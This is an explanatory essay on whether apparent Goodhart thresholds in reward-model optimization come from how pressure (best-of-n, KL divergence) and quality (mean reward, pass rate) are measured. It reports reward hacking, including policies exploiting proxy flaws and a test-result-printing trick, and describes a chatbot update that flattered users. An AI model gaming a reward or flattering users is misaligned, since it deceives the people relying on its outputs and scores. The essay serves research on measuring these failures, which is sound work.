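# Whether apparent Goodhart thresholds are artifacts of how optimization pressure and quality are measured

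## Proxy failure and the two axes on which it is plotted

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control. In machine learning, a system trained to maximize an imperfect score often gets better at the real task for a while, then gets worse while the score keeps rising. The decline is sometimes gradual and sometimes looks abrupt, in which case researchers call it a threshold or a phase transition.

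### A summarizer that learned too much from its judge

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) provides a clear case. A team at OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. No formula exists for a good summary, so the team paid people to compare pairs of summaries and trained a second network, a reward model, to predict which one a person would prefer. They then used the reward model's scores to train the summarizer by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely in many small steps.

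That score is the proxy reward, the imperfect stand-in that training maximizes. The summarizer is the policy. For any post, it assigns a probability to every possible summary, and training changes these probabilities.

The team trained policies with varying amounts of optimization against the reward model and asked people to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgment. Given a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics, one heavily optimized policy wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and added a plea ending in "pls". Most of its other summaries have the same accusing tone and plea, though the team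 noted that they still convey the rough gist of the posts.

Overoptimization is the regime in which proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines a test for it that compares two successive points of a training run and checks whether proxy reward rose while independently assessed performance fell. The paper cautions that the test misses two cases: a policy may exploit a flaw from the very start, or it may gain proxy reward through a flaw without changing quality. Reward hacking, which means earning proxy reward through a flaw in the proxy instead of by doing the task, is therefore the broader term.

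Human judgments are expensive, and plotting a smooth curve takes many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a large reward model and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. They called the large model's score the gold reward, a term researchers now use for any measure of true quality against which they check a proxy.

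*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a proxy and its goal diverge. In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting on the proxy also selects for noise. In the extremal variant, optimization pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In the causal variant, the intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them. In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals games the metric. Gao and colleagues proved that when quality and noise are normally distributed, regressional error alone slows the rise of gold reward but never reverses it, so under those conditions a decline must have another cause.

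### The horizontal axis: optimization pressure

The simplest way to apply optimization pressure is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Gao and colleagues print the results for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A single draw gave a ramble about mussels. The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 30 was a remark about stirring liquids, with a proxy reward of 0.65 and a gold reward of −0.15. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, which the gold model rated above "A sponge", showing that gold reward in such experiments is also a stand-in for quality.

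The number n is one measure of pressure. A more general one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

For each output y, the formula takes the logarithm of how many times likelier y is under the new policy than under the old one, then averages this over the new policy's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise, and training raises the good answer's probability to 90%. The divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If training raises the probability to 100%, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69 nats, and with only these two outcomes, further training towards the good answer cannot increase it.

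Hilton and Gao, in a post for OpenAI, describe a case that makes larger divergences easier to grasp. If the new policy redraws from the old one until an output lands in some chosen set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the old policy's chance of landing in that set. A divergence of 10 nats then means that the new policy produces only outputs that had a combined chance of about 1 in 22,000 under the old one. Hilton and Gao report that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before true quality began to fall. The policy that produced the "pls" summaries was at 250 nats.

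For best-of-n there is a short formula:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and a single draw can be calculated by ranking outputs by proxy reward. Let u be an output's rank, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The rank of a single draw is uniformly distributed, while the rank of the best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-n outputs. For these outputs, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. This is 0.64 nats for best-of-4, about 5.9 for best-of-1,000, and about 10 for best-of-60,000.

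The derivation assumes that no two draws tie, but for years researchers used the formula as an exact equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is the two-answer policy above. Best-of-10 yields the good answer 1,023 times in 1,024, and the true divergence is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.40. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true divergence stays below log 2. The formula is close to the true divergence when every output is so improbable that n draws seldom repeat one. Long free-form texts should usually meet this condition, but two-word answers to riddles may not.

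Other plots use cruder measures. Training steps count the updates to the policy, and compute counts the arithmetic operations used in training. Both measure how much training was done, not how far the policy moved. Model size is the number of adjustable parameters, and on this axis each point is a separately trained system, not a later stage of the same one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) defines optimization power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, and its experiments vary it through model size, training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the noise in its observations. Compute and model size are also the usual horizontal axes in the related dispute over emergent abilities, which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines as abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones,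 and so cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models.

These measures do not convert into one another at a fixed rate. For instance, KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the step count in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs.

### The vertical axis: quality

Mean gold reward is the average score that the gold model, or a panel of people, gives to the policy's outputs. It is continuous, so it can change by any small amount. Win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the policy wins. "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time. Unlike mean reward, win rate has a ceiling. Among n+1 independent draws from the starting policy, each is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n can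 beat a single draw at most n/(n+1) of the time on the reward used for selection. For best-of-4 that limit is 80%, so increasing n further can raise it by less than 20 percentage points.

Pass rate and hacking rate are thresholded metrics because both are computed from a verdict on each output. Pass rate is the share of outputs that clear some bar, such as a program passing its tests. Hacking rate is the share in which a detector or an auditor finds an exploit. Neither rate determines the other, and definitions vary. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a set of text games with known loopholes, counts a game as hacked if the agent triggers any of the loopholes. It also reports a "hack-free win rate", the chance of winning given that the agent did not hack. That win rate could stay steady while the hacking rate rose from zero to 90%. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026),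 the audited pass rate on unseen tasks excludes hacked solutions, because a plain pass rate would count a successful hack as a pass.

Outside the laboratory, nobody has the gold reward. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, then withdrew it within days. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. The company's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no plot of the company's own metrics would have shown a downturn.

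### Three things a threshold can be

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a policy answers a single prompt. The answer is good 49% of the time (true quality 0.9), mediocre 49% of the time (0.6), and a "hack" 2% of the time (0.4). The proxy, which mixes true quality with a spurious feature, scores these answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64 respectively. It ranks the two common answers correctly but gives the rare hack the highest score.

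Best-of-n selects a hack whenever at least one appears among the n draws, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It selects a mediocre answer only if all n draws are mediocre, which has probability 0.49ⁿ.

| n | Share of hacks | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | True KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 | 0.82 |
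| 50 | 64% | 0.633 | 0.582 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 | 3.10 |

The word "threshold" may mean the peak, the point where gold reward stops rising and starts to fall, which here is n = 4. Best-of-4 remains the best policy whether the horizontal axis shows n, log n or KL divergence, but changing the quality metric can change which policy is best. If every answer with true quality above 0.5 counts as a pass, the pass rate is 0.98ⁿ, which is highest at n = 1 and falls with each extra draw. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) write K* for the position of the peak on a KL axis, the divergence budget beyond which gold reward declines. They advise letting the budget grow with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the proxy, so the peak's position depends partly on how much data the proxy was trained on.

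A threshold may instead mean a steep stretch of the curve, where quality drops fast for a small move along the axis. Where the curve is steepest depends on the axis's scale. In the example, gold reward falls fastest near n = 10 when plotted against n and near n = 50 when plotted against log n, although the policies and rewards are the same.

A threshold may also mean a true jump, a change that does not shrink however finely one increases the pressure. Smoothly rescaling either axis can flatten a steep part of the curve, but it cannot remove a jump. The example has no jump, since each further draw raises the share of hacks by less than two percentage points. The hack is a different kind of answer from the good one, yet it takes over gradually, so finding a new kind of behavior after a drop in quality does not show that the policy changed in a jump. Jumps are also hard to establish because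 experimenters measure at a limited number of points and have to infer what happens in between.

Reports of when reward hacking "begins" in training usually rest on a cut-off that the experimenters choose, rather than on any of these. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, the onset is the first step at which the average hacking rate over ten steps reaches 20%, provided the average then stays at 10% or more for the next twenty steps. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) sets the cut-off at 25%. The toy policy crosses 20% at n = 12 and 25% at n = 15, and nothing special happens at either point. A fixed cut-off is still useful for comparing runs, especially if the experimenters choose it in advance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles the arbitrariness better than most by applying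 twelve pairs of cut-offs to each run and reporting the full range of resulting onsets, on the grounds that the exploitation emerges gradually.

### The question

Gold reward can peak and then fall, as it did when human judges rated the summarizer's output. The dispute is over apparent thresholds, the points on a plot where failure seems to begin suddenly, and how much of that suddenness comes from the system rather than the axes.

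One explanation for an apparent Goodhart threshold is the quality metric. A smooth change can look abrupt because researchers score it with a harsh or pass-or-fail measure, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued about emergent abilities in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Another explanation is the pressure measure. Equal increments of n, steps, parameters or nats don't necessarily represent equal increases in pressure, so a steady process can bend sharply when plotted against one of them but not another. A third is that some systems do switch to a different behavior at a critical level of capability, as Pan and colleagues concluded about several of their simulated agents.

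## The case that the quality metric creates the threshold

The argument that a metric can create a threshold comes from research on abilities that appear as language models grow, rather than research on failing proxies. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* collected plots in which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. In one plot, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic below 13 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that such plots were striking because abilities seemed to appear all at once and at model sizes nobody could predict. They argued that the models might be improving steadily throughout and that the scoring could produce both the sharpness and the unpredictability.

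Rylan Schaeffer, the lead author, called the metrics behind the jumps "very harsh judges" in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. Exact string match, for example, gives credit only if the whole answer is right, so a sum with one wrong digit gets the same zero as a sum with a billion wrong digits. A model can therefore improve a lot, from wild guesses to near misses, without any change in its score.

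### From a smooth loss to an apparent jump

Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or short strings of digits. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. Many experiments have found that this loss falls as a power law when models grow, so Schaeffer and colleagues start from

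loss per token = (N/c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. They use the power law only as an illustration, and any smooth decline would do. Undoing the logarithm gives the chance of getting one token right:

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

This chance climbs gradually towards 1. Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and the metric gives credit only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chances multiply:

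accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L · (N/c)^α)

The table applies these formulas to an invented model family whose loss is 1.6 at 100 million parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | All 5 tokens right | All 10 tokens right | Wrong tokens out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 4.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 0.03% | 2.8 |
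| 10 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.8% | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 14% | 0.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.5 |

The last column approximates the token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer. This distance is roughly L(1 − p), and it falls with each increase in model size. Accuracy on 10-token answers is almost zero for the two smallest models and then rises sharply.

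The 10-token column is the 5-token column moved down one row because, under the power law used here, doubling the answer's length lowers accuracy as much as dividing the parameters by ten. On a logarithmic axis, a longer answer therefore shifts the rise in accuracy to larger models without making it steeper, and no tenfold increase in this table adds more than 25 points. Accuracy appears to jump when researchers test only a few sizes. For example, models with 100 million, 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters would have 10-token accuracies of about 0%, 0% and 37%. Schaeffer and colleagues list three causes of an apparent jump, which are a harsh metric, too few test items to measure small models, and too few large models.

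Published GPT-3 results fit the idea that scores on problems with longer answers start to rise only at larger model sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that three-digit addition and subtraction emerge at 13 billion parameters, and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion. Longer problems may be harder for other reasons too, so this is only weak support.

Alpay and Alakkad (2026) prove a related result in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*. They assume that a model's confidence in the right answer approaches 1 as its scale λ grows, with the remaining doubt shrinking like a/λ^α, where α is now positive. Confidence then crosses a threshold τ at a scale of about (a/(1−τ))^(1/α). If the metric requires k correct fields at once, the crossing happens at a scale k^(1/α) times larger. They also tested a panel of current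 language models on structured answers with several fields. The exact-match score stayed near zero until one system crossed the threshold, while a graded score rose smoothly. Because only one system crossed, this illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. They prove that a jump in a thresholded score does not imply a jump in the underlying confidence, but the theorem does not rule out real jumps.

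Before 2023, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had already warned that exact match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". On six tasks, it found that cross-entropy loss improved even among small models whose task scores were flat. The paper still treated the explanation as incomplete, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and there are no token probabilities to multiply.

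Schaeffer and colleagues answered that a single choice can also hide progress. On multiple-choice questions, the usual metric gives 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. A model that gives the correct option 24% and a rival 26% scores 0, while a slightly larger model that reverses these probabilities scores 1. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) describes the general case with a hidden score that grows steadily with scale s, z = a·log(s) + b, and a metric that reports 1 once z exceeds a pass mark. On one question, the reported score truly jumps even though the hidden score grows steadily.

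### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues began with arithmetic because some of the best-known jumps had appeared there. They tested the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's interface, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model multiplied two 2-digit numbers and added two 4-digit numbers, with two worked examples before each problem. As model size increased, accuracy jumped on answers of four or five digits, but the same outputs improved steadily when scored by token edit distance. With longer answers, accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict.

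When they generated more test questions, all four models scored above chance even on plain accuracy, and the scores rose smoothly with model size. The small models could already do a little arithmetic, but the original tests had too few questions to detect it.

However, the curve covers only four model sizes. The two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26, so a line joining their two points could hide a real jump between them. The agreement with the predicted effect of answer length is better evidence than the curve's smoothness, since there is no particular reason to expect a sudden new skill to produce that agreement.

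The second group of data came from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks for language models. The models were private, so the team mostly had to work from published scores. They used an existing "emergence score", which divides a curve's full range by its typical step between neighboring model sizes, so a curve that rises mostly in one step scores high. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most 5 showed any possible emergence. Exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list that Jason Wei, the lead author of *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had annotated by hand.

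The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because if most of the tasks in the suite use those two metrics, most of the emergent cases will fall under them whatever the cause. To avoid this problem, the team held the tasks and models fixed and changed only the metric. They could do this for LaMDA, a Google model family, because BIG-Bench had published its outputs. They took tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump in multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared gap between 1 and the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

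"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that a few results will look like jumps by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes close to 90,000 combinations (the paper says a million, which looks like a slip).

Finally, the team tried to produce emergence in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. They trained small autoencoders, which compress a picture and then rebuild it, on a standard photograph collection. The average rebuilding error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the team counted the pictures whose error fell below particular cut-offs, the count jumped at a certain network size. In another experiment, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) learned to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on one character rose gradually, but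 when a sequence counted only if every character in it was right, the ability seemed to emerge. A classifier of handwritten digits gave the same result.

These experiments show that a metric is enough to produce an abrupt curve, but not that it produced any particular curve in the literature, so the rescored GPT-3 and LaMDA outputs matter more. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that nothing in their paper should be read as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. The Stanford HAI article went further, telling readers not to worry about stumbling on artificial general intelligence by accident and quoting Schaeffer's view that "we should be able to see it coming".

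Later work by some of the same researchers weakens the case for that optimism. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual test questions through each step between a model's raw probabilities and its final score, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For about 90% of the questions on a science benchmark, the raw log-probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. Dividing the probability of the correct option by the total probability of all the listed options cut that share to 40%. Converting the result to a Brier score changed the share little, and converting it to accuracy lowered it further.

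Much of the predictability disappears before any pass mark applies, because the score depends on how the model treats the wrong options as well as the right one. A continuous metric can make a sudden change look gradual and still leave researchers unable to predict its course, so the metric argument explains the sharpness of apparent thresholds better than their unpredictability.

### Whether the errors are independent

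The formula p^L assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues said that this assumption is false for language models, but defended using it because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. Some recent coding benchmarks allow a closer check because they score the same outputs both with and without partial credit.

In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) added up to five instructions about style and structure to programming problems and wrote a small program to check each instruction. Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus followed a single instruction 88.8% of the time. If five instructions were independent and equally hard, it would have followed all five 55% of the time, but it did so only 46.8% of the time. Multiplying the success rates for single instructions therefore gives a roughly correct prediction, though the actual decline is a little steeper, perhaps because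 each instruction is harder to follow alongside others.

In *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the rule fails badly in the other direction. The benchmark has 217 coding tasks with about 33 yes-or-no checks each. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of eight models, passed 86% of the checks and satisfied every check on 28% of the tasks. If the checks were independent, the expected share of tasks would be 0.6%. Not every check applies to every run, but even with 16 checks per task it would be only 8%. Failures evidently cluster, with many on some tasks and none on others.

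All-or-nothing scoring still magnifies small changes in OctoBench, though by less than the formula predicts. When Ding and colleagues showed models the checks they had failed and let them try again, the share of checks ChatGLM-4.6 passed rose from 87.1% to 89.8%, while the share of tasks on which it passed every check rose from 21.4% to 38.2%.

### Carrying the argument over to proxy failure

Schaeffer and colleagues studied abilities that rise with model size, not quality that falls under optimization pressure, so applying their argument to Goodhart thresholds is an inference. But the arithmetic is the same in both directions, so a pass rate that can make steady improvement look sudden can also make steady decay look sudden.

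Suppose an output passes only if it satisfies ten independent checks, and the chance of passing each check is 99%, 93% and 80% at three successive stages of optimization. The chance of passing all ten is then 90%, 48% and 11%. Between the first two stages, the average number of failed checks per output rises from 0.1 to 0.7, which looks like the start of a gentle decline on a plot of partial credit, even though the pass rate has dropped by 42 percentage points.

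This result depends heavily on the checks failing independently. If the ten checks always failed together, the pass rate would equal the rate for a single check and fall from 99% to 93% to 80%, with no collapse. Reward hacking may well be closer to this case. A policy that replaces its answer with a trick, such as a program that prints the expected test results, probably fails most honest checks at once, and the pass rate is then the share of outputs that are not tricks. The multiplication argument therefore applies better to a policy whose outputs get a little worse in many separate respects than to one that swaps one kind of output for another.

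A pass mark can create a sharp drop in the pass rate without any multiplication, but only if the outputs are similar in quality. For example, a policy's average quality might fall by 0.1 at each stage, from 0.7 to 0.3, with a pass mark of 0.5. In the table, quality is assumed to be normally distributed around the average.

| Average quality | Pass rate, outputs alike (standard deviation 0.05) | Pass rate, outputs varied (standard deviation 0.4) |
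|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 100% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 98% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 31% |

Average quality falls at the same speed in both cases. Heavy optimization can make outputs more alike, as happened with the Reddit summarizer. If this is common, pass rates will tend to drop most abruptly just when a policy is failing.

Zhao recommends several checks before accepting a claim of emergence, and most of them also apply to Goodhart thresholds. These checks include replacing exact match with a continuous score and plotting easy and hard items separately. If a benchmark mixes easy and hard items, the easy ones can get worse while the hard ones get better, and the total stays flat until one trend outweighs the other. A proxy-failure plot can hide opposing trends in the same way, for instance when a policy improves on ordinary prompts while it learns to exploit a few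 unusual ones.

The inference is weaker than the original argument about language models. There, the smooth quantity underlying the jump is loss, which training minimizes and which researchers had seen decline smoothly long before this dispute. The quality of a summary or a chatbot's answer has no such natural scale. Anyone can flatten a steep curve by stretching the vertical axis, so a smooth plot means little if the researcher chose the scale to make it smooth. Gold reward is less arbitrary because, in the standard formula for reward models, which Zhao sets out, the difference between two rewards determines the odds that a person prefers one output to the other. A one-unit drop therefore means the same thing anywhere on the curve, to the extent that the gold model is accurate.

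The metric explanation can be tested because it predicts that the abruptness will disappear on a reasonable continuous metric. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, accepts that metric choice explains some reported jumps but points to others that persist in continuous metrics.

### Rare exploits and small samples

The smallest nonzero rate a test can measure depends on the number of outputs. With 100 outputs, it is 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit the resolution of the test, and it was the reason small GPT-3 models seemed unable to do arithmetic.

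It matters at least as much for reward hacking, because exploits can start out extremely rare. For example, an exploit's share of outputs might grow tenfold at each stage of training while an auditor reads 100 outputs per stage.

| True share of exploits | Expected number in 100 outputs | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 63% |
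| 1 in 10 | 10 | over 99.9% |

The exploit grows at a constant rate throughout, but the auditor most likely finds zero, zero, one and ten cases at the four stages and reports that hacking began around the third or fourth. To have a 95% chance of catching the exploit at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 outputs. Finding no cases in a sample of 100 does not establish much, since this would still happen about 5% of the time if the true rate were 3%.

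The cut-offs described in the previous section can make the reported start of hacking even later. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* applies twelve pairs of cut-offs to the gap between the proxy and a clean reward and to the prevalence of the shortcut among high-scoring outputs, then reports the most frequent result as the onset. This is the step at which the shortcut becomes plain, rather than the step at which the policy first uses it. A rule that required half of all outputs to be hacks would put the onset later.

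Small samples can hide the start of a rise in hacking, which can explain why the behavior seems to appear suddenly, but not why it then becomes common so quickly. If the measured hacking rate goes from 10% to 90% between two neighboring checkpoints, with 100 outputs at each, sampling error is not a plausible explanation.

### When the mean and the pass rate disagree

So far the metrics have disagreed about how suddenly quality falls. They can also disagree about whether it falls at all.

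Suppose every output of a policy scores 1 on some quality scale. After further optimization, 80% of the outputs score 2 and 20% score 0. The mean has risen from 1 to 1.6, so a researcher who plots mean gold reward sees progress. A researcher who plots the pass rate of the same outputs with a pass mark of 0.5 sees proxy failure, because the rate has dropped from 100% to 80%. If the pass mark is 1.5, the pass rate has risen from 0% to 80%.

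The reverse also happens. If the policy starts with the mixed outputs and ends with every output at 1, its mean falls from 1.6 to 1 while its pass rate at 0.5 rises from 80% to 100%. Someone tracking the mean would call this overoptimization if the proxy reward had also risen, while someone tracking the pass rate would say the system had become more reliable.

For scores that are never negative, the mean equals the pass rate added up over every possible pass mark. In the example, the mixed outputs have a pass rate of 80% at every mark between 0 and 2, which gives a mean of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The uniform outputs have a pass rate of 100% up to 1 and 0% above it, which gives a mean of 1. If optimization makes outputs worse across the board, the pass rate falls or stays the same at every mark, so neither the mean nor any pass rate can rise. These metrics can move in opposite directions only if some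 outputs improve while others get worse.

Proxy failure often has that form, because a policy can get better at the ordinary task and pick up an exploit at the same time. This happened in the small example in the previous section. Measured quality peaked at best-of-4 on mean gold reward, at a single draw with a pass mark of 0.5, and at best-of-5 when only the good answer counted as a pass. The location of the "threshold" therefore depends on how much lower a hacked answer scores than a mediocre one.

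The right metric depends on what the outputs are for. A person who asks a chatbot for ten slogans and uses the best one loses little if two are useless. A hospital that uses a model to calculate doses cares far more about the share of bad outputs than about the quality of the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that this complicates their own argument, since the best metric may depend on human preferences and they knew of no study of whether people's judgments of quality have thresholds. If they do, a collapsing pass rate may accurately describe users' experience even though the policy changed only gradually.

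## The case that the pressure measure creates the threshold

The steepness of a decline is the change in quality divided by the change in optimization pressure. A continuous quality score addresses only the numerator. Optimization pressure has no natural unit, and the conversion rate between the units in use varies along the curve. In best-of-n sampling, adding 9 draws to 1 increases the policy's KL divergence from the base policy by about 1.4 nats, while adding 9 draws to 1,000 increases it by less than 0.01. The same policies with the same scores can therefore show a steady decline in quality when plotted in one unit and a collapse when plotted in another. Calling the collapse a fact about the system requires explaining why the unit that shows it is the right one.

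### The experiment behind the standard curve

The standard picture of overoptimization comes from Gao and colleagues. Their gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences for InstructGPT, its instruction-following model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The team set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They discarded two even smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

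The starting policy in most runs was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. The team shifted all scores so that this policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. They then optimized against each proxy using best-of-n and, separately, reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no penalty for drifting away from the starting policy.

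With both methods, gold reward rose, peaked and fell while proxy reward went on rising. The team wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and found that two short equations fit the gold reward R well:

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast optimization improves quality at first, and b sets how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce it later. As the proxies got larger, b changed smoothly, and in reinforcement learning a single value of a worked for all of them. The team could therefore predict a proxy's peak gold reward from the proxy's size.

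In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao et al. chose the best-of-n equation after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-60,000, at about 10 nats, and the equation predicted the result well. This is good evidence that nothing abrupt happens between 6 and 10 nats in this setting. The reinforcement learning equation has weaker support because they picked it by trying several forms on the data. It also implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and they think this is wrong. A variant without that flaw extrapolated worse.

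KL divergence has a smooth minimum of zero at the starting policy, so near that policy it grows with the square of the distance moved. Reward usually has no minimum there, so it changes in proportion to the distance. Doubling a small gain in reward therefore quadruples the divergence, and reward at first rises in a straight line when plotted against d, the square root of the divergence.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) had already reported a roughly straight line of this kind during reinforcement learning, and suggested that it might be an upper limit on the reward available at a given divergence. Aouad and colleagues later proved a limit of that shape. If the gold rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy K nats from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), which is about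 2.8 standard deviations at 4 nats. Heavy-tailed rewards could exceed this limit.

The 2022 paper also suggested, tentatively, that the straight stretch might be where training only concentrates the policy on behaviors it already had, rather than teaching it new ones. Any test based on straightness depends on the axis, since a line that is straight against √KL is curved against KL or n. Gao and colleagues used a square-root scale on the horizontal axis of their plots, which is partly why their curves look like smooth arches.

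### One curve on several axes

Suppose best-of-n follows their equation with the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25. The gain is then d − d²/4. Its slope is 1 − d/2, so the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. Squaring d gives the KL divergence, and solving log n − (n−1)/n = KL gives the number of draws, n.

| d | KL (nats) | n | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
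| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The last row extrapolates beyond the 10 nats that the team tested.

The curve is a symmetrical arch when plotted against d. Its slope changes at a constant rate, and no point on it looks like a threshold.

Plotted against KL divergence, the same curve rises quickly and falls slowly. It makes three quarters of its gain in the first nat, peaks at 4 nats, and loses the whole gain over the next 12. A plot against log n starts more gently but otherwise looks much the same, because for large n the divergence is close to log n − 1.

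Plotted against n, on an axis that runs to 24 million, quality appears to plunge from its highest value as soon as optimization begins and then fall slowly to zero. If the plot were a meter wide, the peak would lie less than a hundredth of a millimeter from the left edge. A quarter of the way across, the policy has already lost five sixths of its best gain.

If the axis stops at n = 1,000, the plot shows almost no failure. The gain rises steeply over the first few dozen draws, then appears to level off, and is still 0.95 at n = 1,000. A researcher who stopped there could easily conclude that this policy does not overoptimize.

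These plots show the same policies and differ only in their horizontal scale and where it ends. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated each KL divergence from n alone, without measuring the policy, so their KL axis is n on a stretched scale.

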